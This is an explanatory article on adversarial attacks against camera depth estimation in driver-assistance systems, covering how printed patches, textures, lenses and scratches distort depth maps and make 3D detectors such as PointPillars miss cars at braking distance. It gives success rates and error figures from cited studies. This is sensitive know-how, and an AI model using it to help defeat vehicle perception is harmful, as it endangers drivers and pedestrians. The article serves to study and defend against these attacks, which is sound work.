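# How attacks on camera depth estimates affect 3D object detection, obstacle distance and braking

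## How does a car get the distance to an obstacle from a single camera?

Monocular depth estimation predicts the distance of each pixel from a single camera image, producing a depth map, an image whose pixels hold estimated distances instead of colours. Other sensors get distance more directly. A laser scanner (LiDAR) or a radar sends out a signal and measures what comes back, and a stereo rig compares the views of two cameras. A single camera costs less and takes up less room than any of these, which is much of the reason it appeals to car makers. *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2022) cites Tesla's own presentations for the claim that its production Autopilot uses a neural network for this. *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (2025) describes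 monocular depth estimation as a core component of Tesla's perception.

A depth network infers distance from the appearance of the scene, so an attacker who changes that appearance can change the estimated distance. For example, a printed pattern on the back of a car can add several metres to the car's estimated distance from the camera. This error can grow, shrink or disappear at each stage between the depth network and the brakes: the detector that puts a box around the car, the filter that follows it from frame to frame, and the controller that sets the speed. The driving system's response therefore depends on all of these stages.

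### Why one image does not fix distance

The pinhole camera is the standard simple model of how an image forms. Light from an object passes through a single point and lands on a flat sensor behind it, which makes two similar triangles, one outside the camera and one inside. From them follows

z = fH / s

where z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, H the real height of the object in metres and s its height in the image in pixels. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a car 1.5 m tall that fills 50 pixels of image height. Its distance is 1,000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 m.

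This relation requires H, the object's real height, which can't be measured from the image alone. A truck 3 m tall at 60 m also fills 50 pixels, and so does a toy car 15 cm tall at 3 m. An unknown focal length creates the same ambiguity. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Averages Hide* that an object close to a short lens can look the same as one far from a long lens, and that a picture of a bare wall doesn't show whether the camera was 1 m or 5 m away. When H and f are both known, the relation is accurate enough to measure distance. Cheng and colleagues used it in their road tests to calculate the true distance of the BMW X1 they were following.

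Even when H is known, a small error in s causes a distance error that grows with the square of the distance. In the example above, a one-pixel error in s changes the estimate by about 0.6 m. At 60 m, the same car is only 25 pixels tall, and a one-pixel error changes the estimate by about 2.4 m.

### The cues that stand in for the missing measurement

People can judge depth with one eye closed, and research on human vision has identified the cues they use. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) lists eight: position in the image, occlusion, texture density, linear perspective, apparent size, shading, focus blur and the bluish haze over very distant things. *DepthCues* (2024) builds a benchmark for large vision models from a similar list of six. Most of these cues are little help in calculating the distance to an obstacle. Occlusion, for example,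 shows only which of two objects is closer. Van Dijk and de Croon expected only two of the cues to matter for cars on a road, and each has a formula for calculating distance.

A car can estimate distance from two cues in a single camera image. One is the object's apparent size, which gives distance through the pinhole relation if the system has learned a typical real height H. This works for cars because most are about the same height. The other cue is the point where the object touches the ground. On a flat road, a contact point y pixels below the horizon is at distance Z = fY / y, where f is the focal length in pixels and Y is the camera's height above the road. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.2 m above the road, a contact point 40 pixels below the horizon is 30 m away. This method requires no knowledge of the object, but it does require the horizon's position. If the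 car's nose dips or lifts by just under a quarter of a degree, the horizon shifts by 4 pixels and the estimate changes to 27 m or 33 m.

Engineers knew about that weakness long before depth networks. *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, lists three main sources of error in the ground-contact method: misplacing the bottom edge of the vehicle, misplacing the horizon, and roads that are not flat. It proposes estimating the vehicle's real width over many frames, since that width does not change, and then applying the pinhole relation to width instead of height.

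Van Dijk and de Croon tested which cues one network, MonoDepth, uses to estimate distance. They cut cars out of images from KITTI (a widely used set of driving recordings with laser measurements) and pasted them into other KITTI images at simulated distances of up to three times the original. When they both shrank the car and moved it up towards the horizon, as a real car would appear at that distance, the network's estimate was about right. When they only moved it, the estimates were slightly too far and more scattered. When they only shrank it and left the wheels where they were, the estimate did not change. MonoDepth therefore used the point where the car met the road and more or less ignored the car's size. It corrected only partly for camera tilt, with 60 to 70% of a shift in the horizon showing up in its depth maps. It also needed a strong edge at the bottom of the object. A pasted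 fridge and dog were indistinguishable from the road in the depth maps until the experimenters added a dark shadow underneath.

That finding comes from one network trained on one dataset, and the researchers say they do not know whether others behave the same way. Later work suggests that depth networks use a broader mix of cues. *π-Jack*, by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, bases an attack on the observation that these networks rely heavily on perspective cues. Jiang and colleagues compared images of the same table with and without objects on it, and found that adding objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of 11 recent models. The objects add texture and geometry as well as familiar sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but it does show that the estimated scale depends on what is in the scene.

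Without an attacker, current networks do well on the road. Jiang and colleagues count an image as a failure when fewer than half of its pixels come within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. On KITTI's driving images, MoGe-3 failed on 0.3% when given the camera's true focal length. Over 4,406 images of everyday scenes, the best of 18 evaluations failed on 7.7%, and in 78.8% of all failures the shape of the scene was right and only the overall scale was wrong. Driving is probably an easy case because the camera height, the road and the sizes of cars vary so little, but an attacker can break these regularities.

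### Four routes from the image to a decision

A depth map gives an estimated distance for each pixel but doesn't identify obstacles. The system still has to determine that a group of pixels is a car, for example, and that the car is 30 m away. Four designs do this, and a depth error propagates differently through each.

In a pseudo-LiDAR pipeline, software projects every pixel of the depth map into 3D space at its estimated distance, and a detector designed for laser scans searches the resulting point cloud for objects. The detector outputs 3D boxes, each with a position, a size and a heading, which go to the tracker and the planner. All of this depends on the depth map. Ajadalu (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Depth Backbones and Semantic Cues*, swapped depth networks in such a pipeline while keeping the detector fixed, and also gave the detector extra information about brightness and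 object outlines. The choice of depth network and the geometric accuracy of its output mattered more than the added information.

A direct 3D detector, such as FCOS3D or PGD, predicts an object's box directly from the image, with distance as one of the numbers that describe the box. A related design, the bird's-eye-view detector, moves image features onto a top-down grid and finds objects there. The boxes go to the same tracker and planner. An attack has no point cloud to distort, but the network still estimates distance from the same ambiguous cues.

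The third design separates detection from distance estimation. An ordinary 2D detector draws a rectangle around the car in the colour image, and the system reads a distance from the depth map inside that rectangle. This gives a distance for each obstacle, which can go directly to collision warning, cruise control and emergency braking, or first to a tracker that works out how fast the distance is shrinking. A detector that doesn't use the depth map can still find the car when the depth is badly wrong. Cheng and colleagues raise this as a possible defence but note that the detected car's position relative to the camera car can still be wrong.

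The last design is a network that outputs the distance and speed of the lead vehicle, the one directly ahead in the same lane. Cruise control and braking use these outputs almost directly, and there may be no depth map or 3D box for an engineer to inspect. Older systems did the same job with explicit geometry. Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003), in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, computed distance and its rate of change for an adaptive cruise control that they ran on a test vehicle. Dagan, Mano and colleagues, in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, computed the time to collision directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image.

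### How an attacker makes depth wrong

The earliest attacks changed the pixels of the image after the camera had taken it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, trained four depth networks on KITTI and looked for barely noticeable changes that would push the estimated distance of a chosen car, pedestrian or rider towards 100 m. On the most vulnerable network, the average estimate for these objects rose from about 21 m to about 80 m. On the least vulnerable, it reached 57 m. In one image, the attack could change the estimate for a car from 11.4 m to anything between 4.4 m and 80.8 m, while the estimate for a pole elsewhere in the scene barely changed.

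These figures are still cited as evidence that depth networks are fragile. They are fragile, but the test conditions favored the attackers, who had full knowledge of the network and computed a new change for every image. When they tried the same altered images on a different network, the estimated distances were only 0.9 to 1.7 times those for the clean images. An attacker would also have to break into the system to alter images between the camera and the network. The study is now mainly of historical interest. It established that an attacker can choose an object's estimated distance, but it did not settle whether anyone could do so from the roadside.

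Printed patches were the first answer to that. *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020) describes patterns placed in real scenes and designed to disturb depth estimates only in the area around them. Cheng and colleagues then designed patches that cover a ninth of a car's rear but disturb depth estimates across the car. *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) varied the patch's outline to affect an even larger area. Some attacks put the patch on the road instead of the obstacle, disguised as a road marking, which fits with how much MonoDepth depended on the ground to estimate depth.

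A full texture covers the whole object. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports depth errors of over 10 m from textures printed on vehicle models. The textures were optimised to work across vehicle types and in rain and fog.

An attack can use projected light, which leaves nothing behind on the object. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) shone patterns onto furniture in a 1/12-scale model room until parts of the furniture disappeared from the depth map. The attack worked on a small version of Depth Anything v2, a much more recent network than the others here. The patterns are easy to see, and a projector can only brighten a surface, so the attack would be far harder on a road in daylight.

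An attacker can also alter the camera's optics. In *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) mounted a small lens in front of the camera. A concave lens makes objects look smaller and therefore farther away, and a convex one can do the reverse. They explain the effect by apparent size, but it could also occur in a network like MonoDepth, which ignored size, because a lens that shrinks the car and the road together also moves the wheels towards the horizon. Both formulas then give a larger distance. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result from scratches on the lens cover. Headlights or bright reflections turn each scratch into a streak across the image, and on the nuScenes driving dataset the streaks made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. The scratches affect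 only one car but stay with it wherever it drives, unlike a pattern on a parked van, which affects every car that drives past.

### Too far, too near, uneven

If the system overestimates the distance to an obstacle, it may brake late or not at all. An underestimate may make it brake when the gap is safe, which risks a collision with the traffic behind. Most of the attacks above are designed to make the system overestimate the distance.

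Many errors are also uneven across the object. A patch may push the boot of a car back by 30 m and leave its wheels where they were. For a detector that works on point clouds, the car then loses its shape. If a system uses one distance per rectangle, the effect depends on how it calculates that distance. Suppose a car is at 20 m and a patch pushes 40% of the pixels in its rectangle out to 50 m. The mean over the rectangle is then 32 m, while the median is still 20 m. In their attacks on depth networks, He and colleagues use the mean. Van Dijk and de Croon averaged over a small flat region around the lights, and a patch placed exactly there would shift every depth in that average.

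Experimenters report the size of the error in three main ways. One is the mean depth error over the object. Cheng and colleagues' version averages the absolute difference, in metres, between the attacked and clean depth estimates at each pixel of the object. Because the differences are absolute, the average doesn't show whether the attack made the object seem nearer or farther. In their simulated tests, it measures the change from the network's own clean estimate, not the error relative to the true depth.

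The share of the object affected is the fraction of its pixels whose depth changes by at least 10 m. It shows how much of the object has a large error, which the mean error does not. In one of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, a patch designed without regard to the rest of the car caused a mean error of 8.5 m but affected only 23% of the pixels. Their best design raised the mean error to 16.8 m and the share to 65%. The 10 m threshold is a strict choice for a car 7 m away, where an error of 5 m would already be serious but would not count.

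He and colleagues use signed relative error, which is the estimated distance minus the true distance, divided by the true distance. It is positive when the estimate is too far and negative when it is too near. They subtract the network's error on the clean image to isolate the error the attack adds. If a network estimates that a car 20 m away is at 21 m, and under attack estimates 27 m, the signed relative error rises from +5% to +35%, and the attack accounts for 30 percentage points of it.

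Errors in metres can be compared only when the true distance is also given. A 6 m overestimate is an error of 86% for a car at 7 m and 17% for one at 35 m, and a driving system may well treat the two differently.

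## What happens when a wrong depth map is turned into a point cloud for 3D detection?

In a pseudo-LiDAR pipeline, software computes all three coordinates of every point from the depth map, so an error in a car's estimated depth also distorts its width, height and position on the road. A detector that has learned the shape of cars from point clouds may then put the bounding box in the wrong place or miss the car.

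### From pixels to a 3D box

Wang, Chao and colleagues (2018) proposed the pipeline in *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation* so that they could use laser-scan detectors without a laser. Those detectors were far more accurate than ones that worked from images.

Wang and colleagues mostly used pairs of stereo cameras to estimate the distance Z of each pixel, but they also tried DORN, a network that needs only one camera. The next step is back-projection, which places the pixel in column u and row v at a point in 3D space:

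X = (u − cx)Z / f

Y = (v − cy)Z / f

Here f is the focal length in pixels and (cx, cy) is the pixel straight ahead of the camera, near the middle of the image. X and Y are the point's distances in metres to the right of the camera and below it. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pixel 100 columns to the right of centre with an estimated depth of 20 m has X = 100 × 20 / 1,000 = 2 m. This is the pinhole relation again, now used to calculate real size from distance.

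Wang and colleagues then made the cloud resemble a laser scan. They converted the points to the scanner's coordinate system and deleted any more than 1 m above the scanner, since real scans cover only a limited range of heights. A depth map lacks a laser scanner's measurement of how strongly each surface reflects the beam, so they set the reflectance of every point to 1.0.

For the detection step, they trained two LiDAR detectors from scratch on pseudo-LiDAR. Frustum PointNet starts from a rectangle an image detector has drawn around the car and processes only the points behind it. AVOD combines the camera image with a top-down view of the whole cloud. This difference probably affects how the pipeline fails, because a wrong depth should usually just misplace the box if an image detector has already found the car, while a detector that relies on the cloud to find the car can miss it altogether.

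Benchmarks count a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box by more than a set threshold. Overlap is usually measured as intersection over union, the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together, and KITTI's main threshold for cars is 0.7. A small distance error is enough to fall below it. If a box 4 m long is perfect except that it sits d metres too far away, its intersection over union is (4 − d)/(4 + d), which drops below 0.7 when d exceeds about 0.7 m.

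Average precision combines the share of cars found and the share of boxes that are correct into one score from 0 to 100%. At the 0.7 threshold, on KITTI's moderately difficult cars, Frustum PointNet scored 18.5% with DORN's depth and 68.8% with real laser scans. The 18.5% may be too high, because Wang and colleagues warn that some of DORN's training images may also be in the test set. Newer depth networks have not closed the gap. Ajadalu trained another laser detector, PointRCNN, on pseudo-LiDAR and got 10.5% with NeWCRFs, a network trained specifically to predict distances in metres, and 9.8% with a version of Depth Anything V2. The detectors and scoring rules differ, so these scores do not mean that the pipeline got worse, but they do show that ordinary depth errors spoil most boxes at this threshold even without an attack.

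In *Rethinking Pseudo-LiDAR Representation* (2020), Ma, Liu and colleagues tested which part of the conversion makes the pipeline work by giving one detector different versions of the same information. With only the depth values, it scored 3.5% on moderately difficult cars. Adding the pixel positions u and v raised this to 15.7%, and replacing those with the back-projected X and Y raised it to 22.0%. In another test, they stored the coordinates as an image instead of a point cloud, and the score stayed at 18.4%. This suggests that the gains come from the coordinates rather than the point-cloud format, which Wang and colleagues had credited. Since X and Y are both proportional to Z, an attack on depth corrupts all three coordinates, which the detector relies on most, and changing the format would not prevent that.

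### A uniform error makes the car bigger

Suppose an attack changes the estimated depth of a car's whole rear from Z to Z′. The car still fills the same pixels, so u and v stay the same, and the new sideways position of each point is

X′ = (u − cx)Z′ / f = X × Z′/Z

The same holds for Y. Each point moves along its viewing ray, the straight line from the camera through its pixel. These rays spread out with distance, so the rear of the car grows by a factor of Z′/Z.

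Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is 7 m ahead, and the depth network places it at 13 m. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the car spans about 257 columns of the image. At 13 m, 257 columns correspond to 257 × 13 / 1,000 = 3.3 m, so the car in the point cloud is almost twice its real width and wider than an ordinary lorry.

A car at 7 m that the network puts at 13 m also sinks into the road. If the camera is 1.2 m above the road and the car is 1.5 m tall, the bottom of its tyres is 1.2 m below the camera and its roof is 0.3 m above it. Multiplying both by 13/7 puts the tyres 2.2 m below the camera, which is 1 m under the road surface, and the roof 0.6 m above the camera, making the car 2.8 m tall. A car in the next lane would also move sideways. If its centre was 3.5 m to the right, it ends up 6.5 m to the right, nearly two lanes over. An underestimate has the opposite effect, so a car at 13 m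 that the network puts at 7 m comes out less than 1 m wide and floats about half a metre above the road.

On a small scale, the displaced surface is hard to tell from a real one. Neighbouring points on a surface facing the camera are Z/f apart (13 mm at 13 m), whether or not the surface is really there. A detector would have to identify the error from the object's size or its position relative to the road.

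The distorted shape may well make a car harder to detect. PointPillars, the detector in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, divides the ground into a grid of vertical columns and predicts each box as an adjustment to a template car, which is 1.6 m wide and 3.9 m long in the published settings. A rear 3.3 m wide is about twice the template's width. The surrounding road seems to matter too, and a car whose wheels are 1 m underground does not fit it. When Ajadalu kept the points on cars but removed much of the road and background, the score for KITTI's easy cars fell from 11.9% to 3.9%, although it hardly changed for moderately difficult ones.

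Training on pseudo-LiDAR gives a detector some tolerance, because the training clouds contain the depth network's ordinary errors. Weng and Kitani (2019), in *Monocular 3D Object Detection with Pseudo-LiDAR Point Cloud*, compared such clouds with laser scans and found that the points on a car could be displaced as a group, and that the misalignment was worse for distant cars. If the network places a car at 42 m when it is at 40 m, the car's point cloud is 5% too large, and a detector can learn to tolerate that. An enlargement of 86% is probably beyond anything in its training data. Cheng and colleagues did not test a purely uniform error, though, so it is also possible that a detector would draw an oversized box at 13 m, or fit a normal-sized box to part of the surface.

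Weng and Kitani added a correction that adjusts each 3D box until its outline in the image matches the 2D detection. It would not fix a box that was scaled up with the points, because that box covers the same pixels as the true one, just as a toy car close to the lens can look like a real car farther away.

### An uneven error pulls the car apart

Patches rarely change the estimated depth of a whole car by the same amount. Suppose the boot lid of the car at 7 m is 1.2 m wide, and a patch adds 30 m to its depth but doesn't affect the bumper and wheels. In the point cloud, the bumper and wheels stay in the right place, but the lid appears at 37 m and is 1.2 × 37/7 = 6.3 m wide. If the depth map changes gradually between the two, a trail of points connects them. The detector has fewer points where the car is, and the remaining ones don't have the shape of a car.

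Milder versions of this happen without an attack. Weng and Kitani describe a "long tail" of points behind many objects, which appears because depth networks are inaccurate at object edges. They reduced it by selecting the pixels inside each object's outline instead of a rectangle, which excluded most of the background. This would not remove points displaced by a patch, because their pixels are on the car itself.

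Wang and colleagues showed how sensitive the conversion is by blurring a good depth map, averaging each depth with its neighbours in an 11 × 11 square, and then back-projecting it. The cars stretched far beyond their real proportions, and the researchers judged it essentially impossible to locate them precisely. A blurred depth map looks almost undamaged as an image, but averaging the depths of a car pixel and a background pixel creates a 3D point in the empty space between them.

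Later steps can discard some of the displaced points. Ajadalu kept only depths between 1 and 60 m, so an attack that pushed part of a car beyond 60 m would remove that part from the cloud. PatchNet, Ma and colleagues' detector, takes the average depth inside each rectangle, adds a fixed offset, and treats anything farther away as background. This could help the driver. In the earlier example of a car at 20 m with 40% of the pixels in its rectangle pushed out to 50 m, the average depth is 32 m. With a modest offset, PatchNet would discard the displaced pixels and estimate the box from the correct ones. If the patch moved the whole car, there would be no correct pixels to keep. PointPillars has no such step, so Cheng and colleagues' results provide little evidence about detectors that do.

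An attacker can also try to make a car blend into the background of the depth map. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, criticise attacks that only make a car seem far away, because its outline remains visible in the depth map. They designed a texture for the whole car that makes the estimated depth of its lower and upper parts match the background beside them. They tested it in simulation on PSMNet, the stereo network behind Wang and colleagues' best results. The share of the car's pixels that differed from the background by more than a set threshold fell from 63% to 6%. After back-projection, most of the car's points would lie close to the road or the scenery behind it, leaving the detector little to put a box around. Zhao and colleagues did not measure this; they reported depth errors and collisions, but no detection rate for pseudo-LiDAR.

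### From a printed patch to a missing box

Cheng and colleagues tested the whole process, from a patch on a car to the boxes that PointPillars produced. PointPillars trained on real laser scans does not work on pseudo-LiDAR, because the points have a different density and distribution. The team therefore generated pseudo-LiDAR for all of KITTI's object detection images with Monodepth2, a widely used single-camera depth network, and trained PointPillars from scratch on those point clouds.

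Cheng and colleagues' retrained detector had an average precision of 61.04% on cars, which they compare with 63.49% for the detector in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Their score is much higher than the 18.5% in Wang and colleagues' single-camera test, probably because they used a looser overlap threshold, some test images were also used in training, or both. They don't give the threshold. The score is good evidence that the detector worked on normal cars, but weak evidence of how accurately it placed them.

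For the simulated attacks, they pasted a picture of a car into 100 KITTI scenes at a distance of 7 m. They chose 7 m as the braking distance at 25 mph, which makes it roughly the last point at which a system can detect the car and still avoid hitting it. Without a patch, PointPillars found the car in all 100 scenes. An attack counted as a success if PointPillars missed the patched car in the same scene. They repeated the test with three depth networks and three patch sizes, given here as a share of the car's rear.

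| Depth network | Mean depth error, 1/9 patch | Success, 1/9 patch | Success, 2/9 patch | Success, 1/3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 16.84 m | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| DepthHints | 15.23 m | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Manydepth | 6.31 m | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The smallest patch was therefore enough to make PointPillars miss nearly every car. Making it larger could add little.

For a road test, they then printed a patch designed for Monodepth2, stuck it on the back of the BMW X1, and followed the car at 7 to 10 m, filming with an iPhone 11. They drove three routes, each once without the patch and once with it, and analysed five frames per second. The routes included turns, shadows and different positions of the sun.

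| Route | Detected without patch | Detected with patch | Mean depth error with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.32% | 9.62% | 6.73 m |
| 2 | 85.92% | 2.70% | 8.92 m |
| 3 | 86.57% | 2.49% | 7.68 m |
| All | 90.70% | 5.16% | 7.77 m |

The mean depth error was 0.64 m without the patch. When the patch was present, PointPillars found the car in only 66 of 1,278 frames, a loss of about 94% relative to the clean drives. This is close to the 95% loss in simulation with the same depth network. The agreement is reassuring because pasted images leave out much of what a moving camera records.

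The setting also affected detection on the clean drives. PointPillars missed the unpatched car in about one frame in seven on the second and third routes, but in about one in sixty on the first, which also had the most detections under attack. The clean and patched drives took place separately, so traffic or light could explain some of the difference between them, but hardly a fall from 91% to 5%. Cheng and colleagues don't report whether the 66 detections were consecutive or isolated, which would matter to a tracker because it combines detections over several frames.

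### Why a smaller error hid just as many cars

The patch caused a mean error of 16.84 m on Monodepth2 and only 6.31 m on Manydepth, yet PointPillars missed slightly more cars with Manydepth. The difference between 95% and 98% is three scenes out of 100, which could easily be chance, and even the gap between 93% and 98% is not clear evidence of a real difference. But an error less than half as large was no less effective, and that needs explaining.

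The most likely reason is that both errors were well beyond what the detector could tolerate. For a car at 7 m, a uniform error of 6.31 m would place it at 13.3 m, almost exactly as in the worked example above, and make it 90% too large. An error of 16.84 m would place it at 23.8 m and more than triple its size. Once the point cloud no longer resembles a car, distorting it further makes no difference. Cheng and colleagues did not test detection with patches weak enough to show where the losses begin, so their results cannot show whether PointPillars would start to miss cars at an error of 1 m or 4 m.

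The detector's training may also have contributed, because PointPillars had learned only from Monodepth2's point clouds. Manydepth makes different errors, so its clouds may have been somewhat unfamiliar even without a patch. A smaller distortion could then have been enough to make the detector miss the car. But PointPillars found every unpatched car, so the mismatch alone did not cause any misses. It had not trained on DepthHints' clouds either, yet the patch had its lowest success rate there, despite an error of over 15 m. A fairer comparison would retrain PointPillars for each depth network, as Ajadalu did with PointRCNN.

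How the error is spread over the car could matter too. For a detector that looks for a complete rear end, a few parts moving by 20 m might be worse than a uniform shift with the same mean. Even without attacks, more accurate depth does not always lead to better detection. Wang and colleagues compared two stereo networks, DispNet-C and PSMNet, with error rates of 4.32% and 1.86% on KITTI's stereo benchmark. Frustum PointNet scored higher with the less accurate DispNet-C, at 29.2% against 26.7%. In Ajadalu's comparison, NeWCRFs and Depth Anything V2 estimated the typical depth of cars up to 20 m away with an error of at most 1.5 m in 60.6% and 59.8% of cases. Despite this small difference, NeWCRFs led to better boxes for easy cars, scoring 11.9% against 10.5%. Ajadalu attributes this to sharper object boundaries and more accurate vertical positions, which a single depth per car does not capture.

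The type of detector could also affect the result. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) reports that detectors that group points into grid cells withstand small displacements better than detectors that process points individually. Its example attack shifts points by up to 10 cm. PointPillars groups points into columns that are 16 cm wide in its published settings, so a point shifted by a few centimetres would often stay in the same column. A 6 m error would move the point across more than 37 columns, so grouping is unlikely to help against errors that large.

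### How far the result carries over

Cheng and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the detector missed the car, so their figures measure only how often the car disappeared. They do not report the position error of the boxes that PointPillars still produced. Some of the 5% of frames counted as detections on the road may have had a box at the wrong distance, which could be just as dangerous. The distorted shape is a reasonable explanation for the missing boxes, and their pictures of the point clouds support it, but they did not test the effects of size, shape and height separately.

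The attacker also had to know the depth network. Cheng and colleagues measured the depth errors that patches caused on networks they were not designed for. A patch designed for Monodepth2 caused a mean error of 12.84 m on Monodepth2, but 1.9 m on DepthHints and 0.3 m on Manydepth. They did not run the detector in these cases, but a uniform shift of 0.3 m would leave a 4 m box comfortably above the 0.7 overlap threshold, so that patch might well have failed against Manydepth. Monodepth2, the network used in the road tests, was the easiest of the three to attack, since patches designed for the other two still caused errors of 4.6 and 9.0 m on it.

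All three depth networks date from 2019 to 2021, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with current depth networks in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent study, by He and colleagues, tested scratched lenses on depth networks and 3D detectors separately, without feeding an attacked depth map into a point-cloud detector. Ajadalu's pipeline uses newer depth networks but does not include an attack. The 93 to 98% success rates are therefore strong evidence about one detector and three older depth networks, but only a rough guide to a pipeline an engineer would build today.

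Better training can also reduce the depth error before it reaches the point cloud. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) retrained Monodepth2 on images containing attacked objects. For a patch covering a tenth of the object, the mean depth error fell from 2.71 m to 0.39 m, while the error on ordinary KITTI images rose only from 2.13 m to 2.16 m. If the remaining 0.39 m were spread evenly over a car, its box would still pass the 0.7 threshold. But if the error came from a small area displaced by several metres, the detector would have to recognise the car from its other points.

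## Do detectors that predict a 3D box straight from the image fail in the same way?

A direct 3D detector has no point cloud to distort, so a wrong distance doesn't make the car look oversized or torn. More often, the detector draws a box of normal size in the wrong place. When He et al. attacked direct detectors and depth estimation networks with scratched lenses, the detectors' distances changed much less than those in the dense depth maps. The same detectors could still miss a car altogether, and most benchmark scores don't show whether a box moved or disappeared.

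### One distance per object

A direct 3D detector usually outputs one distance for the whole car instead of one for every pixel. *Delving into Localization Errors for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical design, with seven small output branches on top of a shared network. Three branches find the object in the image and draw a 2D rectangle around it. The other four predict where the centre of the 3D box appears in the image, how far away it is, the box's dimensions and its heading.

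The detector then back-projects only the predicted centre of the box, whereas the pseudo-LiDAR pipeline back-projects thousands of points. In the earlier example, the network puts a car at 13 m when it is really at 7 m. If the car's centre is really 3.5 m to the right, the box ends up 6.5 m to the right, as it would in a point cloud. The box also sinks about 0.4 m into the road. But a separate branch predicts its width, which can therefore stay at about 1.8 m, whereas the car in the point cloud grew to 3.3 m wide. The planner then receives a car of normal size at 13 m and can't tell from the size that the distance is wrong.

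The predicted distance depends on the same cues as a depth map, but many detectors add constraints. A detector can combine the typical height of a car with the pinhole relation to estimate distance. To shift the earlier example's 1.5 m tall car from 30 m to 40 m, an attack would then have to make the network estimate the car's height as 2 m, or its height in the image as 37.5 pixels instead of 50. OVM3D, one of the detectors that He and colleagues attacked, uses typical sizes for each category of object. PGD (probabilistic and geometric depth) links the objects in an image so that each object's distance estimate affects the others.

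Depth is the weakest part of these detectors even without an attack. Ma and colleagues showed this by replacing one output at a time with its true value and measuring the average precision on KITTI's moderately difficult cars. They also did the reverse, replacing one value in fully correct boxes with the network's prediction.

| Output | Score with only this output corrected | Score with only this output predicted |
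|---|---|---|
| None | 11.12% | 99.97% |
| Distance | 38.01% | 25.25% |
| Centre in the image | 23.90% | 46.33% |
| Distance and centre together | 78.84% | 12.13% |
| Box size | 11.96% | 80.50% |
| Heading | 11.88% | 70.89% |

Correcting the distance more than tripled the score, while correcting the size or heading barely changed it. When only the distances were predicted, the score fell by three quarters. (The paper's text gives 18.97% instead of 23.90% for the corrected image centre, but distance matters more either way.) Back-projection uses both the centre and the distance, so their errors multiply, and correcting both helped far more than correcting either alone.

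An error in a car's estimated centre in the image has a limited effect on the position of nearby cars. Ma and colleagues calculated that an error of 8 pixels horizontally and 6 vertically moves a car at 10 m by 0.14 m and a car at 60 m by 0.85 m. Errors in estimated distance often reach several metres. They concluded that placing distant cars accurately enough for the benchmark was almost impossible, and removed cars beyond 60 m from the training data. The score rose from 12.97% to 13.66%, presumably because training could concentrate on cars the network was able to place.

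### How harshly benchmarks judge a shift

An attack can ruin a detector's score by moving boxes less than a metre. Suppose that the true box and the predicted one have the same size and heading, and that the predicted one is d metres too far away along its length L. The boxes share a length of L − d, and together they cover a length of L + d. Their widths and heights are equal and cancel, so

intersection over union = (L − d) / (L + d)

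Setting this equal to a threshold t and solving for d gives the largest shift that still counts as a detection:

d = L(1 − t) / (1 + t)

For a 4 m car and KITTI's threshold of 0.7, this gives the limit of about 0.7 m mentioned earlier. Ma and colleagues get 0.62 m for the average KITTI car, which is 3.53 m long. These limits are the largest possible for each car because the error lies along its longest side. If the car is crossing the road, the error moves the box across the car's width instead, and the limit falls to 0.29 m for a car 1.63 m wide.

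The limit is the same at every distance, although depth errors tend to grow with distance. A shift of 0.7 m is 10% of the distance to a car 7 m away and about 1% of the distance to one 60 m away. With a threshold of 0.5, the limit for a 4 m car rises to 1.33 m. Ma and colleagues' final detector scored 13.66% at the 0.7 threshold and 43.42% at 0.5, which suggests that many of the boxes counted as misses at 0.7 were off by about a metre.

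The nuScenes benchmark measures the distance along the ground between the centres of the two boxes instead of their overlap. It calculates average precision at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and takes the mean, so the score falls in steps as the error grows. The table compares the two rules for a 4 m car.

| Box too far by | Overlap | Counts at KITTI's 0.7 threshold | nuScenes thresholds met |
|---|---|---|---|
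| 0.4 m | 0.82 | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| 0.8 m | 0.67 | No | 3 of 4 |
| 1.7 m | 0.40 | No | 2 of 4 |
| 3.0 m | 0.14 | No | 1 of 4 |
| 7.2 m | 0 | No | 0 of 4 |

Neither rule measures how the car carrying the detector would respond. If the detector puts a car at 52 m when it is at 50 m, the overlap is 0.33, so KITTI's rule counts the real car as missed and the predicted box as a false alarm. A cruise control system that received this box would still register a car ahead, with a distance error of 4%. But in a queue, a car 5 m ahead that the detector puts at 5.6 m passes the 0.7 threshold, although the error is 12%, and 0.6 m may be more than the gap the driver wants to leave. Scores also average over parked cars and cars in other lanes, most of which have no effect on braking.

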